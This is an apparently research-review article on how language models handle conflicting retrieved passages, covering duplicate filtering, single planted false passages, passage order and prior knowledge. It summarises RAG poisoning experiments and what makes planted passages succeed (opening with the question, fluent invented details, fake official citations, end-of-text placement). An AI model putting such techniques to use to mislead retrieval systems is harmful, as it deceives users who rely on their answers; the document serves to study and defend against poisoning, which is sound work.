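Some recent models account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes it exactly. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and asked for the probability of one answer. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other.

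At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.702 independent reports. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.640. Three perfect copies should count as one report, but Haiku weighted them as about 2.9.

The experiment shows that language models can discount copies when they are given the level of dependence between sources. It doesn't show that Opus or GPT-6.1 Sol would discount copied web pages, since retrieved pages don't come with that information. In a further test, the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the other figures. GPT-6.1 Sol then matched the exact answer in 435 of 998 cases and Opus in 319, whereas both matched it in all 998 when they had the full figures.

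Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were perfect copies and less accurate when they were independent. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it closely, which did the most harm when the reports were independent. Their answers had been almost exact in that case, but the instruction raised their mean squared error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

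### Would removing duplicates be enough?

Removing duplicates from the collection or the context avoids relying on the model to discount them, and should reduce accuracy only slightly when the passages are true. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) found that exact copies and machine-written paraphrases didn't significantly improve the correctness of answers, while documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, improved it by 17% to 47%. This is compatible with the strong effects of copying found elsewhere, because a copy may not help a model find an answer that is already in its context, but may still affect which of two rival answers it chooses.

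Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have worked in their own experiment, where the copies were identical, but would be much harder in a realistic collection. To measure how much harder, Metales and colleagues first looked for copying in 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and the copying came mostly through wire services, shared ownership and syndication. Repetition is therefore common in search results even without an attacker.

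The first detector compared overlapping sequences of five words. It detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. The second detector measured how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report were missing from an earlier one. It detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the second detector detected 74% of them. It detected only 11 of 63 articles (17%) in which journalists had reworked material from the same source, because journalists usually add new facts.

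Even a good detector misses some copies, and if a system counts each missed copy as a new source, an attacker gains by sending more. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

Filtering still helped substantially. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of linked copies. Phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when shown all the reports. With one report per group, it accepted 9% when the attacker used plain copies, 14% with rewrites and 34% with rewrites that added invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 showed a similar drop in false claims accepted, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points.

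A filter can also do harm by merging too much. When Liu and colleagues combined text from four separate sources into one record, the probability of the answer it supported fell by 9 to 32 percentage points. A filter could weaken the true side of a conflict between true and false passages in the same way if several outlets had independently confirmed a fact in similar words.

Filtering out copies cannot stop two sources that agree on a falsehood and write about it separately. It also helps little when the first report is enough to convince the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims about invented people after a single report. In a simulated news stream that also included false claims about known facts, showing the model one report per group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from 75% to 65%.

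## Can one false passage outweigh several correct ones?

A single uncontradicted report was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to accept most of the false claims about invented people. Results like this are the basis for the common claim that one poisoned document is enough to mislead a RAG system. That claim can mean that one false passage is enough when no other passage contradicts it, or that one false passage outweighs several true ones. Experiments support the first meaning well, but the evidence for the second is mixed, partly because few experiments record how many true passages accompanied the false one.

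Proportional adoption, one of the rules described earlier, is a baseline for comparison. Under this rule, a model that retrieves one false passage and t true ones gives the false answer with probability 1 / (1 + t), which is 33% with two true passages and 20% with four.

### One planted passage among five

Dahal and Xiong planted either one or five passages per question, using 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers. They scored the answers by searching for the target string and by using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer endorsed the target. The table gives counts out of 100, with the number GPT-4o-mini left undecided in brackets.

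| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the target, clean retrieval | 17 | 2 |
| Contains the target, one planted passage | 60 | 64 |
| Contains the target, five planted passages | 96 | 92 |
| Endorses the target, one planted passage | 35 (9) | 42 (11) |
| Endorses the target, five planted passages | 77 (10) | 59 (25) |

String matching overstates the effect of a single planted passage. On HotpotQA, 60 answers contained the target, but the judge found only 35 that endorsed it. Even if all nine undecided answers endorsed the target, at least 16 of the 60 mentioned it without adopting it. With five planted passages, the gap was smaller, with 96 answers containing the target and 77 endorsing it. One likely reason is that models discuss the target without adopting it more often when the passages conflict. Natural Questions doesn't show the same pattern, though the judge left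 a quarter of its answers undecided with five planted passages.

The planted passages caused most of the new target answers. With a budget of one planted passage, 46 HotpotQA answers contained the target only after the poisoning. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted text and ran the model again, the target disappeared from 45 of them. On Natural Questions, it disappeared from 60 of 62.

Two other models from 2024 were also vulnerable. On HotpotQA, the target appeared in 8 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers with no planted passages, 57 with one per question and 95 with five. For Mistral-7B, the counts were 19, 80 and 100. These counts come from string matching, so they probably overstate adoption too.

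### What the planted passage had to beat

Dahal and Xiong then took the answers that contained the target and reran the model with one planted passage at a time. On HotpotQA, a single passage reproduced the target in 57 of 60 cases at a budget of one and in all 96 at a budget of five. On Natural Questions, the figures were 60 of 64 and 91 of 92.

The control almost certainly removed the genuine passages as well. The context held only one planted passage, so keeping the four genuine ones would have repeated the original run exactly, and the target should have reappeared in all 60 answers. The result therefore doesn't show that one false passage can outweigh four genuine ones, and supports only the first claim, that a planted passage is enough when nothing opposes it.

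The control also covered only questions where the model's answer already contained the target. If the other 40 HotpotQA questions had also been run with only the planted passage, any target answers would have shown where the genuine passages had protected the model.

The original run at a budget of one included genuine passages, but Dahal and Xiong didn't count how many stated the correct answer. Even the 21 contexts with all of the known supporting passages may each have had only one passage that stated it, because HotpotQA questions usually rely on two articles and often only one of them names the answer. The target rate for those contexts, 10 in 21, is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 68%.

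A second run, with ten retrieved passages instead of five, probably adds little evidence that one false passage can outweigh several correct ones, because the extra genuine passages seem to have contained few correct answers. With one planted passage, the target appeared in 59 answers when the system retrieved ten passages and 60 when it retrieved five. In the clean condition, retrieving ten passages raised the number of answers that exactly matched the correct one only from 16 to 19. Both numbers are low because exact matching rejects many correct answers that contain extra words. With five planted passages, the longer list did help. The target count fell from 96 with five retrieved passages, none of them genuine, to 78 with ten.

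Wang and colleagues' addition design doesn't test the second claim either. Its two correct documents supported different valid answers, such as the birth years of two people named Michael Jordan, so a false birth year for one of them contradicted only one correct document.

### Adding correct documents to the collection

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) varied the number of correct documents directly in *MIRAGE* (not the *MIRAGE* by Eletter and colleagues). They planted one document per question in BioASQ, a collection of biomedical texts. The collection also held one to five documents that gave the correct information in different words. The system retrieved five documents, and GPT-4o mini answered.

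In the single-fact version, the planted document targeted one fact, and the question was about that fact. In the whole-document version, it contradicted many facts from one source, and the question could be about any of them. A judge model counted a success only if the answer was wrong and reflected the planted document's false content.

| Correct documents in the collection | Success, single fact | Success, whole document |
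|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 37.6% |

In both versions, the planted document succeeded less often with each correct document added. In the single-fact version, it still succeeded more than half the time with five correct documents in the collection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also reports that most attacks did worse in collections with more correct texts.

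The percentages cover only the trials in which the system retrieved the planted document. With one correct document, the system retrieved the planted one in 757 of 1,000 single-fact trials. The false answer appeared in 78.3% of those (593), or 59% of all single-fact trials. The overall rate for the whole-document version was 19%. With five correct documents, the system retrieved the planted one less often, so the overall single-fact rate was below 48%.

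A more serious limitation is that the correct documents were in the collection but may not have been in the context. When the planted document took one of the five places, at most four correct documents could fit. If all four were there, the false share was 20%, and the 63% success rate is more than three times the rate expected from proportional adoption. If the search usually returned only one or two correct documents, the result is much less surprising. Chen and colleagues don't report how many it returned, so this result is the best evidence for the second claim but not a clean test of it.

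Going from one correct document to five lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.75 for single facts and 0.38 for whole documents. If three more correct documents had reached the context, each with the illustrative weight of 1, single-fact success would have fallen from 78% to about 15%. The actual drop was much smaller, so either few of the added documents reached the context or each one had little weight.

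Adding false documents had a similarly modest effect. When Chen and colleagues kept the correct material fixed and planted five documents instead of one, success rose to 90.2% for single facts and 53.9% for whole documents. Five planted documents could in principle fill the whole context, so the limited success of the whole-document version suggests that competition from correct documents was not the main reason for its failures. A document that contradicts many facts may contain little about the one in the question.

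Retrieving more documents hardly changed the overall number of false answers. In the single-fact version with one correct document, there were 593 false answers per 1,000 trials with five retrieved documents, 585 with ten and 597 with twenty. In cases where the planted document was retrieved, its success rate fell from 78% to 68% to 63%, which looks like dilution, but the longer lists also included it more often. One planted document among twenty was only 5% of the context, but most of the other nineteen were probably irrelevant to the question.

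### Experiments in which the single passage usually lost

Other experiments give much lower rates. In the PopQA test by Xie and colleagues, when two passages supported the model's own answer and one opposed it, the model adopted the opposing answer 19% of the time on average, below the 33% expected under proportional adoption. In He's study of building rules, a single planted passage succeeded in 13% of answers by the strict measure. The expected rate under proportional adoption would be about 22% if all the other references stated the correct value.

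Prior knowledge could explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues kept only questions on which the model had a stable answer of its own, and the two majority passages supported that answer. When the lone passage supported the model's answer instead, the model followed it more often. GPT-4o mini's prior knowledge of the biomedical facts in BioASQ may have been weaker.

How often one false passage succeeds depends on how it is written as well as on the model. Chen and colleagues wrote their documents specifically to persuade. In the same single-fact test, with one correct document in the collection, their documents succeeded in 78% of the cases where they were retrieved, compared with 56% for passages made by the PoisonedRAG method.

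A model can detect that a false document contradicts a better source and still favour the false one, as Chen and colleagues demonstrated with GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. They published a false account of a plane crash in Pennsylvania on a website they had made, and added the page to the model's search results. Reuters had reported five injured passengers. The planted page said that two pedestrians had been injured but nobody on board, and it cited a press release from the US aviation authority that didn't exist. The model detected the conflict but chose the planted version because the page cited official sources, and it suggested that the Reuters figures might be early reports. The paper describes only two such demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate.

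### Fluent text and crude substitutions

Xie and colleagues showed in 2023 that whether a language model ignores text that contradicts what it learned in training depends on how the text was written. Researchers had thought that models mostly ignored such text, but the earlier experiments created it by taking a passage that supported the correct answer and replacing the answer with another name. In one such passage, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. when given this passage.

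Xie and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to write new passages supporting the false answers. One claimed that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the official government website listed it as such, and that the royal palace stood there. When a passage like this was the only evidence, all eight models usually accepted the false answer. With the crude substitutions, the larger models in the Llama 2 and Vicuna families kept their own answers more often than the smaller ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherent text.

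Besides being more coherent, the new passages contained invented supporting details, and a separate model had checked that they clearly supported the false answer. A crude substitution may fail partly because the rest of the passage still supports the original answer.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, in *Memory vs. Context?*. They asked 2,146 questions about six kinds of fact, such as capitals, authors and company founders. Before each question, they gave the model either a one-line falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", or a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. Every model gave false answers more often after the passage than after the one-line falsehood, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, the share of false answers rose from 48% to 94%. The smallest increases, of about one point,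 were in two GPT-2 models that already followed the one-line falsehood more than 90% of the time.

A fluent passage is also longer than one line. To test the effect of length, Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the one-line falsehood and the question. In one older model, Pythia-2.8B, this filler raised the share of false answers about capitals from 29% to 93%. But it lowered the share in many of the newer models, by 39 points in one case, so length alone can't explain an increase that occurred in all 31 models.

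Repetition is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave the Pythia models the same false sentence twice in a row, the share of false answers rose to between 85% and 97%. A passage that elaborates a claim often restates it, so repetition could account for some of its advantage. A study could isolate the effect of coherence by comparing such a passage with a disjointed one of the same length that states the claim equally often.

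For some models, the wording of the question mattered even more than the wording of the falsehood. After a one-line falsehood, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt began a sentence with "Of course" for the model to complete. A model's success rate can therefore be misleading if the experimenter tried only one phrasing. All of these tests, like Xie and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of passage, used false text with no opposing passage, so they concern the first claim.

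### Relevance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested false against true claims less directly, by pairing passages that disagreed. They collected web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, in both orders, and told it to choose an answer using only the text provided. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model chose that paragraph's answer, measured against at least five opposing paragraphs.

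The five models included GPT-4 and Llama 2. For all of them except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate correlated strongly with how closely its text matched the question. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs to see what raised the win rate, comparing each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a first line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing.

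These results help explain why PoisonedRAG passages, which begin with the question, work so well. The question probably makes a passage more convincing as well as easier to retrieve. A genuine encyclopedia paragraph that mentions the answer in passing lacks this advantage. The single-fact and whole-document results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation, because the document aimed at the exact fact in the question succeeded much more often.

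Wan and colleagues tested models that are now old, on contested questions with no agreed correct answer, so their results can't show how often relevance leads a model to choose a falsehood over the truth. Each test also had only one paragraph per side. Their finding about references may not hold for newer models, since in the plane crash demonstration GPT-5 thinking gave the planted page's invented official citations as its reason for trusting it.

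A more recent comparison suggests that the most persuasive kind of false passage differs between models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five single-document attacks on eight models from four companies, using three question sets. Success depended strongly on the model, and the most successful attack on one model was often not the most successful on another. They scored success by string matching, which may have affected the comparison. Even so, testing one attack on one model is a poor basis for general claims about single false passages.

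### True passages that help a false one

When a question needs several facts, a true passage can support a false answer. Comparing the number of true and false passages does not account for this, because it assumes that the true ones oppose the false answer. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. A true passage names the director as Anna Berg, and a planted one falsely states that Anna Berg was born in Oslo. The model needs both passages to reach the false answer, and nothing in the true one contradicts the planted one.

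Dahal and Xiong built a test of this kind, which they call split knowledge, from 311 HotpotQA questions. They ran the model with both passages, only the true one, only the planted one, and neither, keeping the other retrieved passages the same. In a strict case, the target appeared only when the model had both passages. The table gives the number of questions out of 311. Contriever and BGE are two search models.

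| Search and answering model | Target with clean retrieval | Target after planting | Planted passage enough alone | Strict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 18 | 14 | 0 |

The 17 in the first row also supports the earlier interpretation of the removal control. If that control had kept the true passages, it should have reproduced all 27 target answers.

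In 17 of the 27 cases in the first row, the planted passage produced the target without the true one, although Dahal and Xiong had designed it to be insufficient alone. Most of the successes were therefore not the combinations the test was meant to detect. Contriever returned both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions, which also limited the number of strict cases. The seven strict cases are about 5% of those 149.

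Llama-3.1-70B produced no strict cases when it was given the same retrieved passages as the 8B model. But when a planted passage stated the target outright, in the main HotpotQA test, the target appeared in 57 of the larger model's 100 answers, almost as many as for the 8B model.

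## Does the order of the passages decide which answer wins?

A planted passage will often come first in the context, because search results usually run from the best match to the worst and an attacker writes the passage to match the question. If a model gives extra weight to whatever comes first, the false answer has an advantage that the share of false passages doesn't measure. Several of the experiments described earlier can't detect this advantage because they cancel it out. Xie and colleagues shuffled their passages, and Wan and colleagues showed each pair of paragraphs in both orders.

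Experiments with conflicting documents have found that either the first or the last documents can have more influence on a language model's answer. Psychologists call these effects primacy and recency.

### The same two documents, swapped

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu used 920 yes-or-no health questions to measure the effect of passage order. Each question came with two ordinary web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They told the models to answer only YES or NO from the context and compared the probabilities of those two words, so the models wrote no reasoning first. The table gives averages over the six models.

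| Documents shown | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct first, incorrect second | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect first, correct second | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Average accuracy was almost the same as with no documents when the correct document came first, but 11 points lower when the incorrect one did, although the models received the same documents in both orders.

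The accuracy gap understates how many answers depended on order. There are only two possible answers, so a model whose answer changes after the swap must have sided with the same position both times. If it was right with the correct document first and wrong with it second, it followed the first document in both orders. If it was wrong and then right, it followed the last. Let F and L be the shares of questions on which the model followed the first and the last document in this way. Then

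answers changed = F + L,

accuracy gap = F − L.

The paper gives both quantities as percentages for each model, and solving for F and L gives the counts below.

| Model | Accuracy, correct first | Accuracy, incorrect first | Answers changed, of 920 | Followed first | Followed last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 231 | 157 | 74 |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 152 | 109 | 43 |
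| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 232 | 205 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 154 | 140 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 152 | 146 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 105 | 62 | 43 |

Between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers changed when the passages were reordered, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B gave the first document's answer on almost every question where order mattered. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer more often but less consistently, with about a third of the changes favouring the last document.

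For Qwen3.5-9B, the accuracy gap was only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was small even though the model changed 105 answers, because primacy on some questions nearly cancelled recency on others. Some of these changes may have little to do with position. A model that is almost undecided might also change its answer after a trivial rewording of the prompt, and the experiment has no control for this.

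The calibration error in the first table measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Han and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across them. The average error doubled, from 0.084 to 0.168, when the incorrect document came first, because accuracy fell by 11.1 points and average confidence by only 1.1. But the error rose only slightly for Qwen3.5-9B and fell for Meditron3-8B, a model adapted to medicine.

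Adding a correct document that contradicted the incorrect one also had little effect on average confidence, which rose by 0.6 points if the correct document came first and fell by 0.6 points if it came second.

In one example, the question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. One page said that workouts raise protective HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, and the other said that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Both statements could be true, so a careful reader might hesitate, but Qwen3-8B gave "yes" a probability of 1.000 with the pages in one order and 0.000 with the order reversed.

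### Experiments that disagree about the direction

Naphade also found a primacy effect, but a weaker one. When the context held one document for each answer, models were more likely to keep their initial answer if the document supporting it came first. This advantage was 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. The corresponding measure on the health questions, F − L, averaged 11.1 points.

A more finely controlled experiment found a preference for the first text throughout, but its size depended heavily on wording. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two short texts that recommended different words, such as Agile and Waterfall, followed by a question that forced a choice between the two. Fitch ran each of 13 word pairs in four versions, swapping the order of the texts and the word each one recommended, so that any built-in preference for a particular word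 cancelled out.

The first text had the advantage in all ten test conditions. Coming first added between 0.17 and 0.88 to the log-odds of its answer, enough to raise a 50% probability to between 54% and 71%. The conditions all used the same disagreement and differed only in the headings and sentences around it. The effect was largest when the texts had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the answer. It was smallest when the headings presented one text as an official guideline and the other as a team update, and the sentences also differed.

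How a text presented its source could matter more than its position. In the condition that compared the two most cleanly, presenting a text as a recent update instead of an official guideline added 1.05 to the log-odds of its answer, about four times the effect of position. Fitch warns against applying these results to retrieval with many documents, because they come from one model reading two very short texts.

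In health experiments by Amirshahi and colleagues, which paired a true document with a machine-written adversarial one, GPT-4.1 agreed with the medical consensus slightly more often when the true document came last. On questions about general treatments, phrased in a way that favoured the truth, it agreed 7.4% of the time when given one type of adversarial document alone. Adding a true document raised this to 41.1% when the true document came first and 48.8% when it came second. For another type of adversarial document, agreement rose from 1.7% to 39.1% with the true document first and 45.0% with it second.

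They describe the effect of order as minimal, and the confidence intervals overlap. If every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 7.7 points about 8% of the time. The evidence for an effect of order is even weaker because the answers, at most 270 in each order, came from only 27 questions, so they are not independent. The benefit of having the helpful document at all, at least 34 points in these two cases, is much better established than the benefit of putting it second.

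The recency effect was much clearer when text conflicted with numbers. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of 16 artificial risk readings and a written summary that contradicted them. The models had to predict whether the next value would be high or low. They were generally more accurate when the correct source came second, and this order effect was larger for text than for numbers.

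The effect was strongest when one of the two sources was a forecast from an imaginary external tool. When correct observations came first and a wrong forecast came last, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often had almost zero accuracy. Putting the observations last improved it substantially. The models were told that the tool had analysed the same observations, so a forecast that came after them may have looked like a conclusion drawn from them, a relationship that retrieved passages rarely have.

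*The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that source order had opposite effects on two models doing the same task. The models answered questions using two conflicting sources, one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times or Wikipedia and the other from Reddit or 4chan. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when the more trustworthy source came first, calculated from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean the model was more accurate when that source came later.

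| Model | Range over six pairs of sources | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10 to +19 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | −4 to −22 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −9 to +3 | 1 |
| o3-mini | −1 to +2 | 0 |

Putting the most reliable source first would have helped Llama but harmed GPT-4o. The effect of order can also vary for a given model. Qwen3 models strongly favored earlier passages on the health questions but favored later ones in the experiments by Carletti and colleagues.

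The position of the question may explain why the results differ. Han and colleagues and Naphade put the question before the documents and found primacy, while Carletti and colleagues put it after them and found recency. In all three cases, the document nearest the question had the advantage. But Fitch also put the question last and found primacy, so this doesn't always hold.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seem less sensitive to order. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared placing conflicting evidence before and after the correct evidence. The gap between the two orders varied widely across models and kinds of conflict, but it was generally smaller for reasoning models and smallest for o3-mini, which fits the result in *The SMeL Test*. Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, which were easily misled by conflicting evidence, sometimes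 did notably better when the correct evidence came first. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-9B had a small accuracy gap on the health questions even with reasoning turned off.

### Where the false answer sits inside a passage

The order of the documents is separate from where a claim appears within one of them. A false date can be in the last sentence of the first document, for example. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou and colleagues kept the documents in a fixed order and moved the false answer to the beginning, middle or end of one document. The table shows how often models told to trust the documents gave the false answer after answering correctly without documents, averaged over fifteen systems.

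| Place of the false answer in the text | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 37.0% | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Beginning | 31.4% | 35.8% | 29.3% |
| Middle | 30.3% | 32.8% | 26.9% |

The ranking was the same on all three question sets, and it also held on average when the instructions let models rely on their own knowledge. Individual models often had a different ranking. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 gave the false answer about 20% of the time wherever it appeared. Kimi-K3 gave it 26.1% of the time when it appeared at the end, 22.0% in the middle and 18.9% at the beginning.

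Zhou and colleagues also compared the positions question by question for two models, using 300 questions each. Under the strict instructions, the false answer succeeded more often at the end than in the middle, by 10.9 points for one model and 9.6 for the other. It also succeeded about 7 points more often at the end than at the beginning. The differences between the beginning and the middle could be due to chance, as could all the differences under the looser instructions. The better-supported claim is therefore that a falsehood has an advantage at the end of a text when the model is told to trust what it reads.

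This matters for attacks because an attacker directly controls where the claim appears in a planted passage but only indirectly controls where the passage appears in the list. The researchers point out that the result does not show which document in a list has more influence.

### Proposed causes of primacy and recency

The best-known position effect concerns finding information, not choosing between rival claims. Nelson Liu and others reported in 2023 that models did worst on long contexts when the information they needed was near the middle, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025). This effect became known as "lost in the middle", and it gives a U-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against position, much like the curve for people recalling a list of words.

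Salvatore and colleagues argue that the U-shaped curve is partly an adaptation to training. Some text can only be continued correctly with information from far back, while much of it depends on the last few words. To test this, they trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Some models had to repeat the whole list in any order, some only the last one to seven words, and some had to do both.

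Models trained on the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list. Models trained on the second task recalled the later words better. Two GPT-2 models that learned both tasks produced a U-shaped curve, recalling the start and end of the list better than the middle. A larger Llama model still recalled almost everything, though it tended to start from either end. The recency effect followed directly from what the training rewarded, but the primacy effect was harder to explain because the first task rewarded every position equally.

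Their explanation for primacy relies on causal masking, a restriction built into most language models. When such a model processes a word, it can use only that word and the ones before it. It can therefore use the first document when processing the second, but not the other way round. Over several layers, this can favour early text even if no layer is designed to do so.

A simplified example has three blocks of text in order, document A, document B and the question, and spreads attention evenly over every block that each can use. After one layer, A contains only itself, B is half A and half B, and the question is one third of each. In the second layer, the question again takes a third from each block, but B and the question now carry some of A with them:

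A's share = 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 61%,

B's share = 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 28%.

The question's own share is the remaining 11%. Real models learn where to direct their attention, which can strengthen this tendency or reverse it.

Two comparisons support the idea that reading in one direction contributes to primacy. Salvatore and colleagues found strong primacy in an older type of network that also processes text from left to right, but none in T5, a model whose reading component can use the words on both sides of each word.

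They also tested the role of attention sinks. In many models, the first token of a text receives a large share of attention even when it carries little meaning. When the researchers disrupted the layers where this happened, primacy disappeared and the models recalled less of the full list. Recall of the last few words hardly changed, which suggests that primacy and recency depend on partly separate mechanisms.

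These experiments explain why a model might have a position bias, but they don't predict which of two conflicting documents it will follow. Recalling unrelated nouns is a different task from deciding between two claims, and a context of two documents has no middle where a model could overlook one. Failing to find a document also probably didn't cause the changed answers in Naphade's experiment, since the models could usually identify which side each document was on.

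Conventions in ordinary text could also matter. Search results usually list the best match first, while later reports in a series often correct earlier ones. A model that has learned both conventions might reasonably treat order as evidence, and the prompt's wording could determine which convention it applies. None of these experiments tests this explanation, though it would fit the large effect of wording on Gemma 4.

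### Does order matter as much at one against four?

The clearest results on passage order come from tests with one true passage and one false one. A small attack is more likely to produce something like one false passage and four true ones. The three rules described earlier for combining passages give different predictions for that case.

Suppose that, with one passage on each side, the model gives the first passage's answer two times in three. If the model takes a majority vote, order can only break ties, so it has no effect with one false passage against four true ones. Under proportional adoption, the first passage counts double, so the false passage has 2 of the 6 units of weight in first place and 1 of 6 anywhere else. If the model adds up evidence, coming first adds 0.69 to the log-odds of the answer a passage supports. With a weight of 1 for each passage and no initial preference,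 the false answer has log-odds of −3 + 0.69 when the false passage comes first and −3 − 0.69 when a true one does.

| Rule | One against one, false first | One against one, true first | One against four, false first | One against four, true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional adoption | 67% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Adding up evidence | 67% | 33% | 9% | 2% |

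All three rules predict a smaller effect in percentage points than the 33 points with one false passage against one true one, but the relative effect could still be large. Putting the false passage first doubles its chance of success under proportional adoption and almost quadruples it under the third rule. These figures assume that only first place is special. In a longer list, a passage in the middle might count for less than one in last place.

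In the closest experiment, Amirshahi and colleagues used ten passages, always placing the eight on one side before the two on the other. With eight helpful passages followed by two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 often agreed with the medical consensus on every question. With eight passages of the most misleading type followed by two helpful ones, agreement on the general health questions was only about 4%, even with phrasing that favoured the truth.

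This experiment alone can't separate the effect of share from the effect of order, because both favoured the same side. But when the same model read one document from each side, order had only a small effect, which favoured the later document. Primacy is therefore an unlikely explanation for such a large swing, and the eight-to-two majority is a better one. The two passages at the end of the list did not overcome that majority, and it is unknown whether they would have had more effect at the start.

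None of the experiments here moves one false passage through all five positions while keeping the same four true passages. Such a test would take only five runs per question, although the order of the true passages should also vary so that one unusually clear passage doesn't always come first. Comparing the results with runs of the same questions using one true and one false passage would show how much of the order effect remains when the false passage is outnumbered.

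If passage order matters, it also affects how to read a dose-response curve. If an experimenter always adds false passages at the end of the list, a model that favors early passages will look more resistant to them than it would in a system that ranks them first, and a model that favors late passages will look less resistant.

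## When does the model keep its own answer?

In the rule described earlier for adding up evidence, the log-odds of the false answer are a + w(f − t), and the model's prior knowledge helps set the starting point, a. A model that is more confident in the true answer has a lower a, so it takes more false passages to make the false answer as likely as the true one. The table gives the probability of the false answer for three values of a, with no true passages and the illustrative weight of w = 1 per passage.

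| False passages | a = −1 | a = −3 | a = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% | 50% |

The columns follow the same curve, but lowering a by 2 shifts it two passages later. If later passages add less than earlier ones, as several experiments suggest, a confident model needs even more passages before it changes its answer, and it may never change it.

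None of the experiments below varies both the number of false passages and the model's confidence. Most keep the passages fixed and compare models or questions with stronger and weaker prior knowledge. They can show that prior knowledge lowers the rate of false answers for a given number of false passages, but how many more it would take to overcome that knowledge has to be inferred.

### Familiar facts and agreeing passages

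In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou compared a model's closed-book answer with the answer in a document on over 1,200 questions. The table covers cases where only one of the two was correct. In the remaining cases, the model gave neither answer or kept its own wrong answer when the document was correct.

| Model | Kept its own correct answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Adopted the document's correct answer |
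|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
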